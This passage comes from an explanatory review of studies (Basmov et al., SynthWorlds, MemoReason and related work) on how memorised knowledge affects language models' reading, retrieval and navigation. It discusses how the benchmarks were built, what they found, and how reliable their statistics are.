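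GPT-4 with the better prompt, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral had seemed unaffected by memorised facts when the text used plain statements. When it used hypothetical sentences (modals and conditionals), whether a sentence agreed with those facts clearly affected their replies. Basmov and colleagues conclude that tests made only of plain statements overestimate how closely a model keeps to the text it is given.

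### Better prompts

The researchers tried three remedies:

- an explicit instruction to ignore world knowledge and use only the text
- the same instruction followed by a second step, in which the model had to say whether the text contained evidence for its answer, with a "no" changing the answer to "None"
- the same instruction plus the line "Let's think step by step", known as chain-of-thought prompting

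The instruction raised scores for most models, and the second step usually raised them further. Part of this second gain may be an artefact, because the published averages cover only sentences for which "None" was right, and the second step could change an answer to "None" but never the reverse. A model that had only become more reluctant to answer would also have scored higher.

Chain-of-thought prompting had beaten the plain instruction for every model on 100 ordinary reading questions, but on the new sentences it helped GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 and hurt Mixtral. None of the remedies brought the models close to perfect scores. Hypothetical sentences remained harder than plain and negated ones. The differences between real, altered and renamed text shrank, especially for GPT-4, but did not disappear.

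### Limits of the test

Each condition had only 50 items, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect the large drops on hypothetical sentences, but the slightly lower scores on plain renamed text could easily be due to chance. All the conditions also reuse the same 50 facts.

The renaming also changed more than familiarity, since Mary Wollstonecraft is one person and the Zogloxians are a people. The invented name sounds like science fiction, which might affect how a model processes the sentence. Because the researchers selected facts that ChatGPT had memorised, some of the altered sentences may not have contradicted anything LLaMA 2 or Mixtral had learned. This could have made those two models look more faithful on plain statements than they were.

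Basmov and colleagues reason that a model that fails on a single sentence will probably fail on longer texts too. But a longer text often helps the model by making clear elsewhere whether something happened.

### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. More recent studies test parts of it.

The best models now handle negation well in formal puzzles. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly when told which logical reading of "not" to apply. Some models still struggle with negation in ordinary questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, and the models changed their answers in only 28.9 to 62.6% of cases. The latest evidence on hypothetical premises is from 2025, when *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts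 in Counterfactual Reasoning* found that models often relied on memory alone.

Models also still answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on many kinds of unanswerable questions and found that larger models did little better. Training models to reason at length made their abstention 24% worse on average. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models two sources that contradicted each other and included "Can't be answered" among the options, but most of the models usually chose one source's answer.

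Models' reaction to altered text may have changed the most. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that argued for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in health, economics and psychology. They used only questions that all five reliably answered correctly without a document. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Responses that mentioned one were much more likely to keep the answer from memory. The models had no option to abstain, so this test can't show whether a contradiction still makes them reply "None".

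Luo and colleagues also asked the models to do writing tasks based on the false documents, and the models were free to decline. Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others when the result was meant for official use, such as a public leaflet. GPT-5.4 did the work more often, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model.

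## SynthWorlds: one encyclopaedia written with real names and again with invented ones

One-sentence passages can show whether a model reads correctly, but many real tasks also require finding the right documents and combining facts from several of them. Memory could help with each of these. *SynthWorlds*, which Gu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures how much it helps, using two small encyclopaedias. Their articles have the same sentences and links, but one encyclopaedia uses the real names of people, places and organisations, and the other uses invented ones.

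### Sampling a world from Wikidata

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". Software started from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, added some of the entities that Wikidata connects to them, and repeated this for 11 rounds. It then kept only the densest part of the network, in which every entity has at least 19 connections to the others. These connections make it easy to write questions that lead from one page to the next.

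A few relations, such as "instance of" and "located in", dominate Wikidata and would have dominated the sample too. To prevent this, the software chose each relation with a probability proportional to *n*^0.4, where *n* is the number of facts about the entity that use that relation. A relation with 100 facts was therefore about 6 times as likely to be chosen as a relation with one fact, rather than 100 times as likely.

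### New names and shifted dates

The software renames every entity whose Wikidata label begins with a capital letter, so Geoffrey Hinton gets a new name but dogs and oxygen keep theirs. Careless renaming can give clues to the original, as "Torioka" would for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese. It can also produce nonsense, such as a statement that a school was born in a person.

To avoid both problems, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invents each name from a description of the entity's type, without seeing the original name. The software also removes real names from these descriptions. If Wikidata classifies Vancouver as a "city in British Columbia", for example, the software would change this to "city in province of country".

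Some names contain other names, and these have to change together. The software treats two entities as related in name if one label contains the other and Wikidata also records a fact that connects them. It renames the entity with the shorter name first, even if the one with the longer name came first in history. In the researchers' example, Vancouver becomes Metronis. The language model then receives the information that George Vancouver, the naval officer the city was named after, is the namesake of Metronis, and it produces the name Altheon Metronis for him.

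Every date in the invented world is 39 years later than the real one, so the order of events and the time between them stay the same. The researchers left out other numbers, such as heights and populations, because a mountain of 8,848 metres is recognisable as Everest even with a new name.

The page about Mumbai, which becomes Crescendo, shows what the shift preserves:

| Fact | Mumbai | Crescendo |
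|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | Nystoria |
| Start of the settlement | 1507 | 1546 |
| First period of rule | Kingdom of England, 11 May 1661 to 27 March 1668 | Kytarathia, 11 May 1700 to 27 March 1707 |
| Second period of rule | British Raj, 28 June 1858 to 14 August 1947 | Lumeria, 28 June 1897 to 14 August 1986 |
| Start of a twinning arrangement | Honolulu, 20 January 1970 | Jaspis, 20 January 2009 |
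| Membership of a city network | Creative Cities Network, since 2019 | SyncSphere, since 2058 |

Each date keeps its original day and month, and the second period of rule still lasts 89 years. Someone who knows Indian history might recognise a megacity that changed hands on 14 August after 89 years of rule. Every page's dates are shifted by the same number of years, so a reader who identified one page could work out the true dates on all the others. The shift also puts some events in the future, such as Crescendo's network membership, and these future dates mark the text as fiction.

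### Writing the invented version first

Gu and colleagues had a language model write each article with invented names first, then replaced those names with real ones. They chose this order because a model writing about a real place may add facts from its own memory, which it can't do for an invented one. Given a list of facts about Austria, for example, it might mention Vienna even if the list does not. Vienna would then need an invented name too, and the article would no longer match the data behind the questions.

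GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, produced each pair of articles in three steps:

1. It wrote an article from the renamed facts, with instructions to include all of them and add nothing.
2. It attached an identifier to each named entity in the text. These identifiers also serve as links between the pages.
3. It used the identifiers to put the real names back and restored the original dates.

Software then checked that both versions had the same identifiers and that no invented name remained in the real one. It discarded pairs whose wording had changed too much.

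The real-name articles are also new, which is another advantage of this method. A model may know that Robert Silverberg was born in Brooklyn, but it cannot have memorised the sentence that states it here. Both versions have the same slightly stiff prose, such as "The settlement began in 1507", so differences in score can't come from comparing polished Wikipedia text with machine-written text.

### Guessing the entity behind a page

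The researchers next told GPT-5-mini that the names in the renamed pages were fictional and asked it to work out each page's real subject from the dates, events and relationships. They removed every page whose subject it guessed correctly. This test is strict in one respect, because a model answering questions about the invented world normally gets no hint that it is based on a real one. But a stronger model might recognise pages that GPT-5-mini missed.

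Names that the software leaves unchanged can also reveal who or what an article is about. Einsteinium keeps its name because its label begins with a lowercase letter, so an article saying that the element honours a certain scientist would identify him as Einstein. The researchers removed such pages too.

Removing recognisable pages probably makes the measured effect of memory smaller. The comparison remains fair because both versions of each page are removed, but the remaining pages are those whose facts identify their subject less clearly, and memory may be less useful on them.

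The finished encyclopaedias have 6,290 pages each and cover 161,000 facts. Building them and their questions cost $372 in language model fees. The guessing test accounted for $188 of this because GPT-5-mini reasoned at length about each page. Inventing all the names cost six cents. A new pair of worlds is therefore cheap to make if the old one ends up in training data.

Two researchers compared 798 facts with the 28 pages that should state them. They found no contradictions, so the rate is probably below 0.4%, and the pages included 98.8% of the facts. Another researcher checked 30 pairs of questions and approved them all. But one of the paper's six sample questions, from the real-name version, asks when the teacher of a Bulgarian monarch's mother began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed. Such errors would make the real-name questions harder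 and narrow the gap between the two worlds.

### Two forms of the knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues measure in two settings the knowledge advantage gap, which is the score with real names minus the score with invented ones. In the baseline setting, the model answers questions without supporting text or chooses links by their names alone. In the augmented setting, it also gets search results or the text of the pages. Subtracting the augmented gap from the baseline gap shows how far the extra text makes up for the lack of memorised facts. A negative result means the text helped more with real names, where the model already had an advantage.

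SynthWorlds describes the baseline gap as the pure contribution of memory. This assumes that a model without the text can do no better than chance in the renamed world. The assumption holds for the questions, where models without the text scored between 0.2 and 1.8 out of 100 in the renamed world. It is less certain for navigation, where models using only the names of links reached 13 to 20% of their targets in the renamed world.

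### Questions that span several pages

The first task has 1,200 multi-hop questions, each combining two to four facts from different pages. One asks in what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. The model has to identify the writer, Harlan Ellison, and then find the year of his nomination, 1971. Every question has a renamed version with the same structure.

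Four models answered the questions in four conditions. In one, a search program looked for relevant pages once. In another, the model wrote one sentence of reasoning and the program searched again using that sentence, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In the easiest condition, the model received all the pages it needed, plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for GPT-5-mini and the gaps for all four models. The two called gpt-oss are OpenAI models with downloadable weights. All four are small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

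| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, renamed | GPT-5-mini, gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, gap | gpt-oss-20b, gap | gpt-oss-120b, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Searching and reasoning in turn | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| All needed pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −9.2 |

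When the models had all the pages, all four scored higher on the renamed questions, unlike in *MemoReason*. GPT-5-mini's 2-point difference could be due to chance, but the other three models' differences are too large for that. Invented names evidently don't make these articles harder to understand. Gu and colleagues suggest that memorised facts distract models from the text when the articles use real names.

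The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Another sample question asks which conflict William I, the German emperor, took part in, and the expected answer is the Napoleonic Wars. He was also in the Franco-Prussian War, so a model that remembered this could give a true answer and get no credit. Real people also have several names, so if the expected answer were "William I, German Emperor", a model that wrote "Wilhelm I" would get only about a third of the credit. In the invented world, a model knows no other names or facts to answer with.

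### Does poor search explain the gap?

A single search roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's score in the real-name world but widened the gap from 21.4 to 25.4 points. Gu and colleagues conclude that differences in search quality are a main cause of the gap, because the search found fewer of the needed pages in the renamed world and the gap vanished when the models received every page.

The search program, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to extract names and facts from the pages and builds an index from them. It uses a second model to compare the meanings of texts. With one search, its top five results included 56.1% of the needed pages when the encyclopaedia used real names and 45.0% when it used invented ones. The figures were almost identical for the other three models.

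It is hard to tell how many correct answers were lost because of this 11-point difference. Suppose 100 questions need two pages each, and renaming makes the search miss 22 more of the 200 pages. If the 22 pages belong to different questions for which the search would otherwise have found both pages, 22 more questions lack a page they need. If they are both pages for 11 such questions, only 11 more do. If they all belong to questions that already lacked their other page, the loss makes no difference.

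Memory would also produce a large gap even if the search worked equally well in both worlds. In a simple model, the text yields an answer to a fraction *r* of the questions and memory supplies one for a fraction *k* of the rest, so the gap is (1 − *r*)*k*. Using GPT-5-mini's renamed score after one search for *r* (0.244) and its real closed-book score for *k* (0.216) gives a gap of 16 points, out of the 25 observed. Across all four models, the same calculation leaves between 4 and 9 points unexplained. The estimate is rough, since F1 is not quite a probability and the questions on which the search fails may also be harder to answer from memory.

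Poorer search in the renamed world could explain the remaining points, but so could memory of single facts. Suppose a question asks who Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named after. If the search finds only the page about Reynolds, which mentions Vancouver, the model can still answer "George Vancouver" from memory. In the renamed world, the equivalent page mentions Metronis, and the model has no memory of who that city is named after.

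This would also explain why one search can widen the gap. Suppose a question needs two facts, and a model knows each with a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. It can answer 25% of such questions closed-book, and 50% once it has the page with the first fact. With renamed entities, its score stays near zero even with that page, because it still lacks the second fact. The gap therefore doubles, even though the search performed equally well in both worlds. Gu and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a sign that a single search reinforces reliance on memory, but in this example the search makes the model's memory more useful without making the model rely on it more. The gap widened in all four models tested, but the increases of 1.3 to 5.3 points are each small enough to be due to chance.

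The experiment with all the pages supplied shows that the gap depends on missing pages, but it does not show that the gap arises because renamed pages are harder to find. Because the two worlds are paired, researchers could test this directly by giving the model the same pages in both, such as those the search found for the renamed version of each question. Any gap that remained could not come from the search.

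Another paper provides better evidence that unfamiliar names can make search worse. Many search programs are dense retrievers, which convert questions and passages into lists of numbers called vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the question's. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) compared a dense retriever with BM25, an older method based on matching words. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever found the answer in its top 20 passages for 79.3% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On a set of questions with many rarely mentioned entities, BM25 did better, finding the answer for 71.2% of questions compared with the dense retriever's 56.8%.

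*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a review of search methods, offers the explanation that a dense retriever often recognises the type of thing a question is about, such as a location, but confuses the particular thing with similar ones.

Yamada and colleagues also gave their dense retriever an extra vector for each entity, computed from Wikipedia passages about it. This raised its score on the rare entities by over 12 points. About two-thirds of the gain remained when they filled these vectors with random numbers, which contain no facts. The retriever's difficulty therefore seems to have been more in telling names apart than in lacking facts about the entities.

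Newer dense retrievers do about as well as BM25 on these questions, so the problem may be shrinking. But HippoRAG 2 uses a recent dense retriever and still found fewer pages when the names were invented. Testing BM25 on both encyclopaedias would help locate the cause, because word matching requires no prior knowledge of a name.

Alternating between searching and reasoning helped most in the renamed version, where models couldn't rely on memorised facts. A model that reads that its subject was born in Metronis can search for Metronis next. Alternating raised the share of pages GPT-5-mini found from 45.0% to 52.2% in the renamed version and from 56.1% to 58.9% in the real one. Its score rose by almost 14 points on the renamed version and by 4.5 on the real one. Gemini's score on the renamed version more than doubled, from 17.2 to 38.3, which reduced the gap between its real and renamed scores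 to 8.5 points.

The gaps of the two gpt-oss models, however, narrowed mainly because the models did worse with real names. Both struggled with the format that the method requires, and their real-name scores were 10.3 and 5.2 points lower than with a single search. The larger model's renamed score rose by only 1.5 points, and the smaller one's fell.

### Finding a page by following links

The second task resembles the Wikipedia game, in which players get from one article to another using only the links. A model might have to get from Geoffrey Hinton's article to Ryan Reynolds's, and could reason that the University of Toronto is a promising link because both men have ties to Canada. It can click a link or go back to an earlier page, and has 30 steps to reach the target. The shortest route between the two pages is typically 5 steps and never more than 11.

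Six models tried to follow links from one page to another for 1,000 pairs of pages, under two conditions. With links only, a model saw the target's title and the links on the current page. With page text, it could also read the current article and the target article. The table gives the percentage of targets reached.

| Model | Links only: real | Links only: renamed | Links only: gap | Page text: real | Page text: renamed | Page text: gap |
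|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 | 13.2 | 15.4 | 31.5 | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 16.2 | 23.7 | 45.6 | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 45.4 | 28.5 | 16.9 |

Page text raised success in the renamed world by 9 to 14 percentage points and in the real world by no more than 6. GPT-5-mini gained only 1.5 points in the real world, which could easily be chance. One would expect this pattern if the models already knew much of what is in the real articles. Training a model to reason at length didn't make up for missing knowledge, since Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than Kimi K2 Instruct in either world.

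The gap in navigation remained large in every model when the text was available, unlike the gap on the questions. Navigation involves no search program that might fail, although the model still reads only the target's page and the pages it visits. Gu and colleagues argue that memorised facts provide shortcuts, because they help a model predict where a link leads before it opens the page.

To support this, SynthWorlds counted how often a model's written reasoning mentioned an entity that had not appeared on any page so far. One model trying to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Belgian geography, although it had not yet seen the word "Belgium". With links only, GPT-5-mini mentioned such entities in 48% of its steps and Gemini in 60%. With page text, the figures fell to 35% and 15%. In the invented world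 the rate was zero, because a model cannot recall invented places.

These counts show that the models recalled real facts while navigating, but not how much those facts helped them. When page text became available, Gemini's rate of mentions fell by three-quarters and GPT-5-mini's by about a quarter, yet both models' gaps shrank by around a third. This suggests that mentions are a poor measure of shortcuts. Page text also lowers the count automatically, because once the article on Ghent has mentioned Belgium, Belgium no longer counts as an outside entity, even if the model already knew about it. It would be more informative to compare how often steps with and without such mentions moved closer to the target.

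In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models try to reach target pages within a set of 549,232 from the real Wikipedia, using only link titles. They also asked each model, for 1,000 pairs of pages, whether one linked directly to the other. Among models without special training in reasoning, those better at recognising links tended to reach more targets. Yet some reasoning models succeeded up to 20 percentage points more often than others with similar knowledge, so planning matters too. Models that know more may also be better planners, so comparing different models is less convincing than the SynthWorlds comparison of one model in two worlds.

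SynthWorlds has a weakness of its own, because renaming removes descriptions that many real names contain. On the page about Robert Silverberg, the "Hugo Award for Best Novel" becomes "The Prose Pursuit" and the "Hugo Award for Best Short Story" becomes "The Wordsmith's Triumph". Someone who had never heard of the Hugo Awards could tell from the original names, but not easily from the new ones, that both are prizes for fiction and that they belong together. The rule for related names doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when one entity's whole name is part of another's and a recorded fact connects the two.

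The loss could make planning harder. Ziomek and colleagues examined 18 games by each of two strong models and found that Gemini 3 explicitly planned to go through a broad, well-connected page in 72% of its games and Claude Opus 4.5 in 94%. SynthWorlds recommends the same strategy in its prompt and gives countries as an example. To follow this advice, a model has to recognise a country, and when it sees only links, "Kytarathia" is much less clearly a country than "Kingdom of England". Part of the benefit of page text in the renamed world may be that it explains what kind of thing each name refers to.

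A program can play this game well by matching words alone. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026), in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, tested a simple program that compares the words in each linked article's summary with those in the target's summary, giving more weight to rare words. It has no stored facts about Napoleon or Belgium, but it navigated the English Wikipedia effectively, with up to 100 steps per game. Models that compare the meanings of sentences did about as well as the largest open language models without reasoning, and only somewhat worse when they saw titles instead of summaries.

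Running the same word-matching program on both SynthWorlds encyclopaedias would show how much the names contribute. Any advantage the program had with the real names would come from their informative wording, and the researchers could compare it with the 31-point gap they found for GPT-5-mini.

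## MemoReason: Wikipedia passages and their fictitious twins

*MemoReason*, which Tighidet and colleagues at the bank BNP Paribas, Sorbonne University and the advertising company Criteo released in September 2026, pairs 100 real passages with copies in which almost all names, numbers and dates are different. People wrote the original passages, whereas Gu and colleagues had a language model write both of their encyclopaedias. The model being tested always receives the whole passage, so a search program can't cause any difference in score.

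Most of the passages are introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, and some are news reports about public attacks. Both versions of a passage come with the same questions, whereas CofCA, an earlier benchmark, had different questions for its real and fictitious passages.

The method comes from GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 test that turns school maths problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. An encyclopaedia passage is harder to rewrite this way because it may contain dozens of names and figures that depend on each other.

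### Turning a passage into a template

One of the renamed passages is recognisably the history of France:

| | Real | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Velanthor |
| Year of liberation | 1944 | 1938 |
| Short-lived state that followed | Fourth Republic | Tessarine Commonwealth |
| War during which it ended | Algerian War | Telvoran Conflict |
| Current state | Fifth Republic | Sovereign Pact Stability Council |
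| Founder | Charles de Gaulle | Tarvien Molquesp |
| Year of founding | 1958 | 1949 |
| Years from liberation to founding | 14 | 11 |

The last row is the answer to one of the questions. Producing such a pair takes five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, marks every replaceable item in the passage and gives it one of 14 types, such as person, place, award or law. Linked forms share a label, so "French" changes whenever "France" does.
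2. The model drafts rules that any replacement must obey.
3. It drafts the questions. It writes an answer that depends on the marked items as a formula, here the year of founding minus the year of liberation, so that software can work out the right answer for every copy.
4. People check all of this. Fifteen annotators spent about 200 hours on the task and changed almost half of the questions and answers. A later audit found another 15 flawed questions, which the researchers corrected.
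5. Claude Opus 4.6 invents names, and the researchers check that no such name appears on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. A solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, chooses the new figures and dates.

The rules keep the new passage consistent. If a report gives 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. A number in front of "players" must be at least 2. Two consecutive years must stay consecutive, and events must stay in order. The solver also picks values fairly close to the originals, to avoid implausible results such as a person living to 800.

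No rule fixes the interval between liberation and founding, so it can change from 14 years to 11. A model that answers "14" about Velanthor has therefore probably used memorised facts about France. SynthWorlds moves every date by 39 years, so the answer to this question would be the same in both versions.

The rules do not preserve everything that the original names convey. "Fourth Republic" and "Fifth Republic" are obviously successive versions of one state, but "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" sounds like a government agency, even though the passage calls it a semi-presidential system. Even a reader who knew nothing about France would probably find the renamed passage harder, so part of any drop in score could come from clumsier text.

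The renamed passages may also contain clues to their originals. Annotators made some descriptions, such as "the greatest sprinter", vaguer for this reason. Unlike Gu and colleagues, however, Tighidet and colleagues did not ask a model to guess the real subjects. A model that recognised Velanthor as France might recall the wrong dates or find the passage easier to follow.

### Variant, invariant and refusal questions

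Each passage has 12 questions, one for every combination of four question types and three answer classes. Extractive questions ask for something the passage states outright. Arithmetic questions need a calculation, temporal questions need reasoning about dates or durations, and inference questions need some other kind of reasoning.

The answer classes differ in how replacement affects the right answer. In this table, the variant question is from the benchmark and the other two are illustrations.

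| Answer class | Question | France | Velanthor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | How many years separated the liberation and the founding of the current state? | 14 | 11 |
| Invariant | What system of government does the country have? | Semi-presidential | Semi-presidential |
| Refusal | How many soldiers died in the war? | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

With ten renamed copies of each passage, the benchmark has 1,200 real items and 12,000 renamed ones. The prompt instructs the model to use only the document, to give the shortest possible answer, and to reply "Cannot be determined" if the document doesn't contain enough information to answer. Software accepts answers that exactly match the expected one, and a language model judges whether any others mean the same thing. This judge agreed with a human on all 200 answers in a trial.

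### Twelve thousand items from a hundred passages

For each question, Tighidet and colleagues calculate a paired difference:

difference = share of the ten renamed copies answered correctly − score on the real version (1 or 0)

A model that answers correctly for France and for seven of the ten copies gets 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. A model that answers incorrectly for France but correctly for four copies gets 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. The knowledge advantage gap is the average of these differences over all questions, with the sign reversed.

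The 12,000 renamed items are much weaker evidence than 12,000 unrelated questions would be. If a passage is confusing, a model may do badly on all 12 of its questions and on most of its copies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error of the score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

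Tighidet and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole passages, a form of bootstrapping. They draw 100 passages at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep each passage's questions and copies with it. They calculate the average difference for this sample, then repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

Pairing makes the estimated difference between scores more precise, because the difficulty shared by both versions of a question cancels out in the subtraction. Miller explains this for two models that answer the same questions, and the reasoning also applies to one model that answers two versions of each question. If the two scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference.

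### How large the drop is

The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 15.7%. The largest drop was for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one kind of question, inference with variant answers. The model is from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family of open models and has only 7 billion parameters. It answered 69% of the real questions correctly and 53.3% of the renamed ones.

The confidence interval is wide, from 6.5 to 24.8 points, because the estimate uses only one question per passage. The drop is also the largest among 108 results (nine models, four question types and three answer classes). The largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller drop.

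The overall gaps are much smaller. The three columns on the right cover only questions that require reasoning, not extractive ones. A negative gap means the model did better on the renamed passages.

| Model | All questions: real (%) | All questions: renamed (%) | All questions: gap | Variant: gap | Invariant: gap | Refusal: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
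| gpt-oss-120b | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 | 7.0 | 3.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.74 | 6.5 | 4.2 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 6.6 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
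| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 7.8 | 6.0 | −4.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was the most accurate of the nine models, though stronger models have appeared since. Its error rate rose by 3.37 points, from 4.33% on the real passages to 7.70% on the fictitious ones. This was a factor of 1.78, the largest relative increase of any model. For Llama-3.1-8B, which also made many mistakes on the real passages, the factor was only 1.06.

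A small overall gap can also hide many individual changes. Llama's published results imply that, out of 100 pairs of a real question and its renamed copy, the model answered about 6.9 correctly only in the real version and 5.5 only in the renamed one. Sonnet's corresponding figures are 5.3 and 1.9. Renaming therefore turned some wrong answers into right ones for both models, and for Llama these gains offset most of the losses.

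Questions with variant answers account for most of the effect. On those that required reasoning, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and every drop was statistically significant. By contrast, the models tested by Gu and colleagues did better with invented names when they had all the pages they needed.

Most models had their largest losses on inference questions. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and date problems follow patterns common in training data, while inference questions are more varied and give models fewer patterns to rely on.

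Reasoning can't explain the whole drop, because the models also lost an average of 5.5 points on extractive questions with variant answers, compared with 7.2 on the reasoning questions. The larger gpt-oss model answered all 100 of the real extractive questions correctly but only 92.2% of the renamed ones. Much of the drop evidently occurs when a model has to find or copy an unfamiliar name or number, before any reasoning begins.

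On invariant reasoning questions, where the right answer stayed the same, the average loss was only about 2 points, and three of the nine models had a significant drop. The smaller loss than on variant questions suggests that something about the answer itself matters, such as whether a model has stored it or has seen the word before. If familiar passages were simply easier to read, the losses would probably be similar for both classes. However, the two classes contain different questions, so the invariant ones may just be easier to answer despite strange names.

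Tighidet and colleagues propose that memorised facts make models more likely to answer questions about real subjects, instead of refusing, when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The results give this little support. On reasoning questions, four of the nine models refused correctly more often with the renamed passages, and five did so less often. On extractive refusal questions, six models did better with the renamed passages, but none by more than 2.9 points.

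### More reasoning does not close the gap

The two OLMo models provide a rough test of whether reasoning at length makes a model depend less on familiar content. OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, unlike OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. When asked how many years passed between Velanthor's liberation and the founding of its current state, Instruct answered "9". Think made a long calculation, in which it suggested that "1949" might be a typo for 1949, and gave the correct answer, 11.

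On reasoning questions overall, Think scored 15.00 points higher than Instruct with the real passages and 12.62 points higher with the renamed ones, so the gap between its real and renamed scores was 2.38 points wider than Instruct's. The two models were trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the only cause.

Changing how long a single model reasons is a cleaner test. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at three settings:

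| Reasoning effort | Real (%) | Renamed (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Medium effort gave the best scores in both versions. The gap between the versions was significant at all three effort settings, and its size did not differ significantly between them. If the gap came only from errors that more careful calculation would catch, extra effort should have narrowed it.

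The gap also changed little when Tighidet and colleagues varied how randomly two models picked their words, by no more than 0.3 points for either model.

### Changing only the names or only the numbers

Full replacement changes names and values (numbers and dates) together. To separate their effects, the researchers replaced one kind at a time and asked three models the 400 invariant questions, whose answers stay the same in every version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

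| Model | Real | Only values changed | Only names changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.25 | 57.65 | 54.47 | 53.65 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.50 | 73.75 | 73.17 | 71.70 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.50 | 82.05 | 84.77 | 82.55 |

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score fell by 3.78 points when only the names were changed and barely fell when only the values were changed. Qwen lost 4.45 points with new values and 1.73 with new names. Among these single changes, only the 3.78-point and 4.45-point losses were significant, so the data can't show that either model was unaffected by the other kind of change. With only three models and opposite patterns, the results don't establish which kind matters more in general.

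Changing only the values produces altered text, which puts false dates and figures next to real names. Changing the names as well produces renamed text. This difference might explain why Qwen scored half a point lower with only the values changed than with everything changed, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

The researchers looked for the same kind of conflict in passages where they had replaced only 10 to 90% of the items, chosen at random. Such a passage might state that de Gaulle founded the Sovereign Pact Stability Council. Mixed passages could be the hardest because a question may depend on both a real item and a new one. If a question depends on two items and each is replaced with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one is new is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when half of the items are new, 32% when 80% are new, and zero when all are new.

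Accuracy did reach its lowest point when 50 to 80% of the items were new. Sonnet scored 95.67% on the real passages, 91.88% with 80% replacement and 92.30% with full replacement. From its lowest point to full replacement, accuracy rose by 0.42 to 0.87 points for six of the seven models tested, and by only 0.07 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between the passage and memory, but acknowledge that they have not shown the recovery to be significant. The models were all tested on versions of the same 100 passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be. Even if the recovery is real, it is small. Sonnet lost 3.79 points and then regained 0.42, so conflict in mixed passages seems to add little to the effect of replacement.

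### How often the real answer reappears

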